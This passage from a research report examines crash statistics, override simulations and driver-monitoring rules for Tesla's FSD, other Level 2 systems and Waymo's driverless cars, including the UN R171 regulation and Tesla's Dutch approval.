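share of failures missed = crashes ÷ (crashes + crashes prevented by an override)

This treats every missed failure as a crash, which isn't true at an empty intersection, but it shows how much is missing from crash files, which supply only the number of crashes. Wang and Zhou's collection of takeovers leaves out the failures that drivers missed. Combining the two wouldn't fill these gaps, because they cover different cars, roads and years.

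Investigators also choose which crashes to study closely. Condon counts 46 NHTSA special crash investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance systems in about a decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 crashes under the federal reporting rule that began in 2021. The crashes studied in detail are therefore few and unusually severe. They probably include a larger share of drivers who didn't brake at all, because braking even one second before impact can make a crash survivable.

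Crash files are better at explaining how supervision fails. They show that drivers don't always react even when they have enough time. In 59 of NHTSA's cases, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in Tempe even a person paid to supervise the system didn't use the time available. The files also show that a driver's input can be part of the failure. Most simulator studies can't show this because they count any braking or steering as a successful takeover.

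Of the seven crashes described individually here, five happened at road intersections, one at the entrance to a farm and one between intersections. None happened at a rail crossing or on a marked crosswalk. Investigators have published a probable cause for three of the seven, and none of those three drivers tried to stop the car in time and failed. Reports of drivers who braked promptly but ran out of room would be especially useful for crosswalks and rail crossings, where the timing calculations suggest that good supervision may not be enough.

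## What crash rates show for ordinary drivers, trained safety drivers and driverless cars

Crash rates account for miles driven safely, which crash files leave out, so researchers can use them to compare cars that customers supervise, cars that trained employees supervise, and cars with nobody at the wheel. Driverless cars have the lowest published injury-crash rates at intersections. A car can therefore be safe there without a human driver, but that doesn't mean any particular Level 2 car would be.

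### Customers using highway systems

IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have found little evidence that cars with Level 2 systems crash less often. In 2021, HLDI studied insurance claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis. According to IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction, and BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant reduction.

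HLDI counted claims from every kind of road, so it could have missed a benefit limited to highways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states. Cicchino counted only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally, which these systems should prevent. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

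The table compares cars that had a Level 2 system with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| Cars and crash type | Highways | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
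| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Rogue's better highway results probably came from something about the cars or their owners other than the driver-assistance system. Rogues with the system also did better on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have had it on. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, because the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark.

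The check on slow roads isn't perfect, though, because Cicchino couldn't separate mileage by road type. If owners with ProPILOT did more of their driving on highways, they would have fewer crashes on slow streets because they drove there less. The extra highway driving would also hide part of any real benefit on highways.

She also knew only which cars had a system, not whether it was on. Suppose drivers use a system for 40% of their highway miles and it halves their crash rate while it is on. Cars with the system would then have only 20% fewer highway crashes, which is well within the confidence interval for BMW. The study is better at ruling out a very large benefit than a moderate one. The systems are also old, and Cicchino's two crash types provide almost no evidence about intersections, crosswalks or rail crossings.

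### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's figures include city streets. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. With that many collisions, chance alone would change the rate by only about 7% either way, so the dispute is over what to compare the rate with.

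In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car on FSD was ten times safer. Tesla lowered the claim to about seven times after changing its method that November. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters asked to review the method called the results misleading marketing, according to a reprint of the investigation in Carrier Management (2026). Koopman calls Tesla's November report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

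The largest problem is that the two sets of figures define a crash differently. Tesla counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When a former NHTSA statistician compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. If the same correction applies to the newer claim, its sevenfold advantage falls to a little over twofold.

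The statistician did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other problems. Teslas average 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of every make have more safety features, so some of the advantage comes from the cars rather than from FSD.

Drivers also use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. According to figures Cicchino cites, US interstates carried 26% of miles in 2021 but had 10% of crashes, so crashes per mile were about three times as common on other roads. In 2025, highways made up 63% of miles with FSD on and 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Even if FSD made no difference on any type of road, it would appear to cut crashes by about 17% because of where people used it. In a comparison between those two groups, this effect couldn't exceed 32%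 however dangerous the other roads were, so the mix of roads can't produce a sevenfold difference by itself.

Even on the same type of road, comparing crash rates for FSD and manual driving can mislead, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Some of the Tesla owners Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed avoided it in places they found difficult. If a driver takes over before an awkward left turn, any crash during the turn may be counted as a manual-driving crash.

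Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The shorter window can leave out crashes in which FSD created the danger. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, about a quarter of drivers who took over while closing on another vehicle needed more than five seconds to end the danger. The longer window can count too many crashes, since it includes those after nearly half a minute of manual driving. At an intersection, a crash after a late override usually happens within five seconds, so the choice of window probably matters less there.

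Tesla's count may omit some crashes. Two senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it argues on its website that the federal sample of tow-away crashes is the closest match to its own definition of a major collision. It says other federal databases cover mostly minor crashes or only fatal ones. This doesn't answer the objection that the same sample also identifies crashes in which airbags deployed. Tesla accepts that its assumptions could make the US average too high or too low.

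Tesla's better argument is that the fairest comparison is with manually driven Teslas. This comparison largely avoids the problems with crash definitions, and the cars are more alike. *Article 39*, Tesla's case to European regulators, reports that cars on FSD in North America had fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features: 69% fewer on main through roads, 50% fewer on busier town streets and 40% fewer on local streets.

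Neither vehicle age across the whole US fleet nor the share of highway driving can explain these large differences. But Tesla warns against treating them as proof of cause and effect. It couldn't adjust for congestion, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as unprotected turns. It also counted FSD only on cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, so the manually driven cars were probably older on average.

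Tesla also gave its disputed comparison with average drivers to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026).

Even a perfect comparison would measure the system and its driver together. One major collision every 5.3 million miles could mean that FSD makes a dangerous error every 5,300 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of these errors, or that it makes one every 530,000 miles and drivers catch 90%. The system depends far more on its driver in the first case.

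Tesla has video that could help separate the two. Two former employees who reviewed footage told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the videos, and nobody has said how many there are. If the accounts are right, these drivers prevented crashes that would otherwise have counted in the collision rate.

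### Replaying what trained drivers prevented

Researchers can estimate what an override prevented by replaying it in a simulator and letting the car continue without the human, a method called counterfactual simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to test drives by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

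Researchers simulated what the car would have done in the few seconds after the automated system disengaged if the driver hadn't taken over. They gave the car's software the position, speed and sensor data from the moment of disengagement, then checked whether the simulated car would have hit another road user. If not, the override hadn't prevented a collision.

If the two did overlap, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and checked again for a collision. Otherwise, the replay could show a crash that a person would have avoided. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the operator sees that the person isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind runs into it, but only because that vehicle's driver had no reason to brake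 in the real event.

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Waymo counted every contact, however slight.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning, mostly at intersections | 1 | 14 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
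| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but less severely because the operator stepped in. The operators therefore prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. In most of the others, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, which the operators could do little to prevent.

The operators did much better when vehicles were crossing or turning. They prevented at least 12 of these 15 contacts, and possibly 14. In one case, a truck failed to stop at a stop sign, much as in the Delray Beach crash. The operator avoided the truck, but in the simulation the Waymo hit it after braking from 44 to 31 mph.

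Of all the evidence, this comes closest to measuring the share of dangerous events that supervisors miss, because it includes both collisions and overrides that prevented collisions. But 15 events are too few for a precise figure. Nearly all 47 contacts also involved a mistake by another road user, so the results show that trained people can be good at anticipating other drivers' errors. That may be easier than noticing their own car has missed a red light.

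Useful overrides were also rare. Fewer than one disengagement in 1,000 prevented a contact, according to simulations, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total. Many of them presumably had nothing to do with safety.

Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The model predicts a single response for each road user, although real people's responses vary. Waymo also built the model and used it to judge its own cars, so an independent replay would be more convincing.

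Waymo's operators were highly trained, and customers may well do worse. Trained operators can fail too, as Uber's crash in Tempe shows. Tesla could run the same kind of replay on its customers' overrides, but its published crash figures don't include one.

### Tesla's trained drivers and robotaxi monitors

Results from Tesla's European test drivers are another clue to how much supervision contributes. Tesla trains these drivers to use FSD with as little human input as possible. With FSD on, automatic emergency braking activated 37 times in about 54,000 miles on local streets, or 683 times per million miles. The rate for European customers driving manually was about the same, at 654. In North America, where customers supervise FSD, the rate on local streets was 84% lower with FSD than in manual driving.

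One possible explanation is that customers often step in before emergency braking activates. But the same trained drivers also held back on every other type of European road, and emergency braking there was at least 70% less frequent with FSD. Tesla attributes the local-street result to limited mileage and changes in software version, which is also plausible.

Tesla reports no collisions caused by FSD in 793,000 miles of this European testing. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as one collision every 264,000 miles, so it can't by itself confirm the much lower rate Tesla reports for customers.

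Tesla reports that FSD passed 99.2% of intersection tests and 99.7% of crosswalk tests in separate testing on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. By Tesla's standard, FSD failed about one intersection test in 125 and one crosswalk test in 333, though most of these failures were presumably minor.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with employees supervising from the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. The employees in the car had a harder job than Waymo's operators because they couldn't keep a foot over the brake pedal.

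The service has had crashes, but they don't yet reliably show how well the monitors perform. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, which federal rules don't make companies report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Tesla also usually redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the monitor intervened, or whether anyone could have.

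The fleet is also small. Reuters reported about 50 robotaxis in Austin in May 2026, some still with monitors on board. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.8 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about six injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's estimate for Austin. Robotaxis with the same underlying crash rate could easily have anywhere from three to ten by chance.

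Crash data for trained supervisors at other companies have a similar gap. Teoh and colleagues found 211 crashes between 2021 and 2024 in which a highly automated vehicle had a driver on board, but they found no matching mileage. Without it, nobody can calculate from those reports whether the vehicles crashed more or less often with a driver on board.

### Driverless cars

The evidence for driverless service is much stronger. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The table includes only crashes in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault.

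| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Kusano and colleagues had already reported similar reductions in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the reductions were 96% at intersections and 92% for pedestrians. They have held while the mileage has grown nearly fivefold.

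The expected numbers include an adjustment for human drivers' crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without it, the expected number of intersection crashes would fall from 404 to about 275, but Waymo's 15 would still be about 95% fewer. Waymo's cars often travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the result either. It doesn't protect pedestrians, and there were also 95% fewer intersection crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

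Teoh and colleagues, who are independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large advantage. They read descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers through 2024. Their rate of side-impact and angle crashes, the types most typical of intersections, was 61% lower (confidence interval 41% to 74%). The pedestrian estimate was based on a single crash, so it was too uncertain to show a difference.

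In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of MIT, who had written that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a comparable trip with a human driver. Since then, the independent study and data from more miles have made that position much harder to defend for Waymo. They don't settle the question for other companies.

Driverless Waymos still hurt people. Teoh and colleagues mention one that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The NTSB has opened an investigation.

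### Whether a car needs a human inside

Waymo's results show that injury crashes at intersections can be rare without a human in the driver's seat. Staff can help the car remotely in confusing situations, but nobody sits behind the wheel ready to brake when it misses something. A perfect supervisor in that seat could have prevented at most 15 injury crashes at intersections in 271 million miles, or one every 18 million miles. A real supervisor would have prevented fewer and might have caused some by overriding the car needlessly.

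In 2019, by contrast, Waymo's operators still prevented more contacts than occurred. The value of a supervising human therefore depends heavily on how good the system is, and can fall as the system improves.

None of this shows that a Tesla would be as safe if its driver stopped paying attention. Waymo's cars have a broader set of sensors than Tesla's, which rely on cameras. Waymo also maps each city in detail before starting service there, while Tesla's customers can use FSD on any type of road. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied, and warn that the results might not apply even to Waymo's future locations.

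Crash rates for Tesla's supervised cars and Waymo's driverless ones are hard to compare directly. Waymo reports one crash that deployed its own car's airbags about every 20 million miles, while Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million. The two companies may define these crashes differently, and their cars drive on different roads. Tesla's FSD covers most of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer but speeds are higher. The figures also don't show what would happen if Tesla removed the driver or Waymo added one.

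The crash rate for human drivers also includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or distracted. Being safer than the average driver therefore doesn't mean being safer than a sober, attentive person in the same car, and no crash rate covers only such people.

### Crosswalks and rail crossings

None of these crash datasets separates out crashes at crosswalks. Waymo's pedestrian category includes people hit anywhere on the street, and Tesla's collision rates by road type don't distinguish crosswalks from the rest of the road.

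None of these datasets counts crashes at rail crossings separately either. Waymo's 11 crash types don't include them, nor do the categories used by Cicchino, Schwall and colleagues, or Teoh and colleagues. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that the company started a project on rail crossings after news reports of failures there, but Tesla's collision figures don't show whether the project worked.

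A separate category might not help much, because collisions with trains are rare. Suppose human drivers hit a train once every billion miles (an invented rate). At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 collisions over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a record of zero would prove almost nothing. Even the 4.4 billion miles driven on FSD would produce only four or five. Researchers would learn more by counting how often cars fail to stop at crossings, including when no train is coming.

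## What tests of driver monitoring show

Driver monitoring can detect that a driver has looked away from the road for several seconds, but not that a driver who is watching the road hasn't realised the car is about to run a red light. Better monitoring should therefore help drivers miss fewer of the system's errors, but they will still miss some.

### How a monitor works

According to the Dutch edition of Tesla's manual, FSD uses a cabin camera to monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. The monitoring keeps working when the eyes aren't fully visible, for example behind sunglasses. If the hands and arms aren't clearly visible, the car periodically prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly instead.

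A driver who keeps looking away goes through these stages:

1. The display shows a warning, which disappears once the driver looks back at the road.
2. If the driver ignores repeated prompts, the warnings escalate.
3. FSD switches off for the rest of the drive and tells the driver to steer. Tesla calls this a "strikeout".
4. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.
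5. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends both FSD and Autosteer on that car for a week.

Tesla removes a strikeout after three and a half days if the driver doesn't get another in that time. A driver who got one every four days would therefore collect about 90 a year without ever being suspended. Tesla adds up the strikeouts of everyone who drives a car, so a careful driver can lose access because of a careless one.

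Stopping the car isn't always safe. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an unresponsive driver was a factor. The manual doesn't specify whether a car with an unresponsive driver would avoid stopping in a junction or on a rail crossing.

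Tesla admits that the monitor may "fail to issue alerts when the driver is inattentive", and may warn drivers who are paying attention. Some drivers deliberately evade monitoring.

### Looking at the road and being ready to override

A camera can check whether the driver is looking in roughly the right direction, but seeing a red light is only the first step in overriding a car that has not detected it.

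*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) sets the main international rules for Level 2 systems. It states that monitoring systems look for physical signs and are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The drivers who hit an object on the Swedish test track while looking straight at it would have passed a check for physical signs.

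Hand position is closer to a measure of readiness, but it matters mainly when the car steers the wrong way, and at a red light or crosswalk the driver usually needs to brake. Neither Tesla's manual nor the UN regulation describes any check on where the driver's right foot is, so a driver with crossed legs could count as attentive.

Even gaze can be hard to measure. In a draft test protocol, Euro NCAP (2024), Europe's car-safety rating programme, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the driver turns the head and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, the driver keeps the head facing forwards and moves mainly the eyes, as when glancing down at a phone. A system that relies on head position would probably miss lizard movements. The UN regulation allows carmakers to use head position when the system can't determine where the eyes are looking.

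The draft also defines a "high sensitivity mode", in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. This may be more useful than another reminder, because the car could brake sooner for a pedestrian without waiting for the driver to look up. The mode wouldn't help if the car hadn't detected the pedestrian.

### How long a driver can look away

The UN regulation sets the latest time for each warning, but carmakers can warn sooner. The distances below are for a car traveling at 25 mph.

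| Time looking away | What must have happened by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | First warning to look at the road | 56 m |
| 8 s | Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 89 m |
| 13 s | Alert telling the driver to take control | 145 m |
| 18 s | Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 201 m |

If the driver looks away just when a car at 25 mph should begin braking for a red light, the car can cross the stop line about three seconds before the first warning is due.

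These deadlines also apply only above 10 km/h (6 mph), so the regulation doesn't limit how long a driver can look at a phone while waiting at a red light. Some of the crashes in NHTSA's notice involved cars that moved off on red. A later version of the rules may deal with this. *UN R171* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists a late change that adds a condition about the last two seconds before a car drives off.

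In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) argued before the rules were final that five seconds was too long to let drivers look away. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He wanted a limit of two seconds, or at most the 3.5 seconds that EU rules on distraction warnings normally allow above 50 km/h. Those rules allow six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h, which he considers backwards because people walk and cycle where cars drive at those speeds.

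The Uber crash in Tempe shows how much the limit can matter. The safety driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The table estimates what would have happened if a warning had sounded at each limit and the driver had then reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² from 44 mph.

| Limit on looking away | Warning before impact | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
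| 2 s | 4 s | Car stops about 20 metres short |
| 3.5 s | 2.5 s | Car hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph |
| 5 s | 1 s | No time to brake |

A real driver would probably take longer than 1.5 seconds, because they would first have to look up and find the hazard. But the best argument for monitoring, which the table leaves out, is that it can act long before the emergency. Earlier in the trip, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Under the UN deadlines, the car would have warned her repeatedly and begun to stop before that glance ended. That might have changed how she supervised the rest of the trip.

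The five-second limit is still much stricter than the older European rules. According to Mütze, those rules only required the system to check whether the driver was holding the wheel, and allowed it to wait 15 seconds before the first warning and a minute before switching itself off.

A shorter limit would trigger more warnings, including some for drivers who are reading a road sign or looking for a side street. Drivers who come to see the warnings as a nuisance may respond just enough to silence them.

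### Whether warnings work

In a month-long study by Mueller and colleagues, new Tesla drivers answered reminders faster but looked away more. A camera might have monitored the drivers better than the steering-wheel sensors in those cars.

Neither that study nor the Swedish test-track experiment compared warned drivers with similar drivers who faced the same errors without warnings. A better test would randomly assign drivers different limits, stage a missed red light after several weeks of ordinary use, and count how many drivers braked in time. Without that comparison, researchers can say that warnings change where drivers look, but not how many more errors drivers catch as a result.

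Safety ratings assess a car's safeguards and don't measure how many errors its drivers catch. IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for Level 2 systems in March 2024. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, its lowest grade. The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

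IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in Autobody News, said that no system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each. This suggests that carmakers could improve their systems by copying existing safeguards, in some cases with a software update. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall, so their ratings don't describe the cars on sale now.

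IIHS does not appear to have published newer safeguard ratings. Its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* describes award requirements that include crash prevention tests but no safeguards for Level 2 systems. Tesla's Model Y won the Top Safety Pick+ award for 2026, and a buyer could easily take that as a sign that the car supervises its driver well, which the award doesn't measure.

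### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in the largest real-world attempt to strengthen driver monitoring. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The recall followed the NHTSA investigation that reviewed 956 Autopilot crashes.

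Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update included extra checks when the driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access. The check near traffic controls is unusual because it targets the places where the driver is most likely to be needed. However, the update was for Autosteer, which Tesla never meant for city streets.

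By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This doesn't show that their drivers became more attentive.

Within months, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a separate query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It listed 20 crashes and had concerns from its preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had said that part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and that drivers could easily turn it off again. The drivers who most need stricter monitoring are probably the least likely to turn it on.

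The 20 crashes after the update are weaker evidence against the remedy than the optional design is. NHTSA gave no mileage and no comparable crash count from before the update, so the remedy could have prevented many crashes even though 20 still occurred. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

Tesla no longer requires American drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Musk has publicly suggested that texting can be acceptable in some traffic. The Dutch edition of the manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices at all. In either country, a driver reading a message at a junction has the same few seconds to notice an error.

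### What the rules require at intersections

The UN regulation applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards.

For turns, roundabouts and similar manoeuvres, UNECE requires carmakers to design the system to respond to traffic lights, stop signs, zebra crossings and crossing traffic. The phrase "designed to" marks requirements that are hard to verify from the car's performance, so officials mainly assess the design. Read literally, these clauses don't cover a car that stays in its lane and drives straight through a red light, although a more general clause requires the system to respond to its surroundings. None of the clauses on manoeuvres mentions rail crossings.

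Another requirement could do more for supervision. The car's actions, including those caused by a failure, must remain controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time. If regulators applied the requirement strictly to red lights, a car would have to brake early enough that the driver could notice when it didn't brake and still stop at the line. The timing calculations suggest that a car braking at 3 m/s² from 25 mph wouldn't give the average driver enough time.

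Under the original rules, drivers are expected to keep their hands on the wheel, and the section on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself is blank. A UN committee adopted a newer version in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. It allows the car to start manoeuvres by itself with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including city streets, as ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains.

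Regulators have also discussed allowing hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads. A proposed definition in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) excludes any road with intersections, pedestrian crossings or rail crossings at the same level. The exclusion makes sense because drivers are most likely to need to override the system at these three places.

By contrast, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 without requiring hands on the wheel, and the Dutch manual allows drivers to use it on city streets. RDW did this under Article 39, an EU exemption for new technology. To qualify, a carmaker has to show that its system is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

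| Rules | Hands in city traffic | Who starts a turn |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation, original version | On the wheel | Driver starts or confirms it |
| UN regulation, newer version | On the wheel | Car may start it |
| Tesla's Dutch approval | Off the wheel but free | Car may start it |

RDW's case for the approval depends heavily on monitoring. RDW first wrote that strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, described FSD as "at least as safe". RDW did more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing, and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD in test vehicles. The people supervising those vehicles were probably trained drivers, so the data from that driving probably can't show how well monitoring works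 on ordinary owners.

Early results from Dutch customers are encouraging but limited. RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) without any "relevant incidents", a term it doesn't define. At the rate Tesla reports for North America, one major collision every 5.3 million miles, there would have been about three. Even if "relevant" covers every major collision, there would be none about 6% of the time by chance at that rate. The average car had also covered only 600 kilometres, and some drivers may become complacent later. RDW has asked Tesla for monthly reports instead of yearly ones, so it should see any change sooner.

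Popa reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. Tesla also pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails that Reuters obtained (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The secrecy and the pressure are both reasons to want an independent review, though neither shows that RDW's was poor.

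Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), took a generally positive view of FSD in June but had not yet accepted the approval. It described monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management" and wanted to be sure that drivers could really intervene. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, possibly while it is turning, and keep watching the traffic. This matters more in the middle of a left turn than at a red light, where the driver can brake without touching the wheel.

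Traficom also noted that drivers could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which means 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², this increases the stopping distance from about 35 metres to 62. Even an attentive driver could then be unable to stop for a pedestrian they could have avoided at the limit.

With Italy's support in November, 12 of the 27 EU member states favoured extending the approval, three fewer than Tesla needs, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes the vote on 15 December as possible but not certain.

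The UN regulation requires carmakers to report yearly on serious crashes, distance driven, and how often the car stopped because the driver didn't respond. They don't have to report how often drivers overrode the system or how many of those overrides corrected an error, so the reports won't show how well drivers supervise.

China is writing its own national standard. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative asked whether, before countries expanded the regulation again, anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The official leading the drafting replied that each new version added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems in the last one. The chair invited all delegations to send safety data. The meeting record doesn't describe what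 China's standard will require at intersections.
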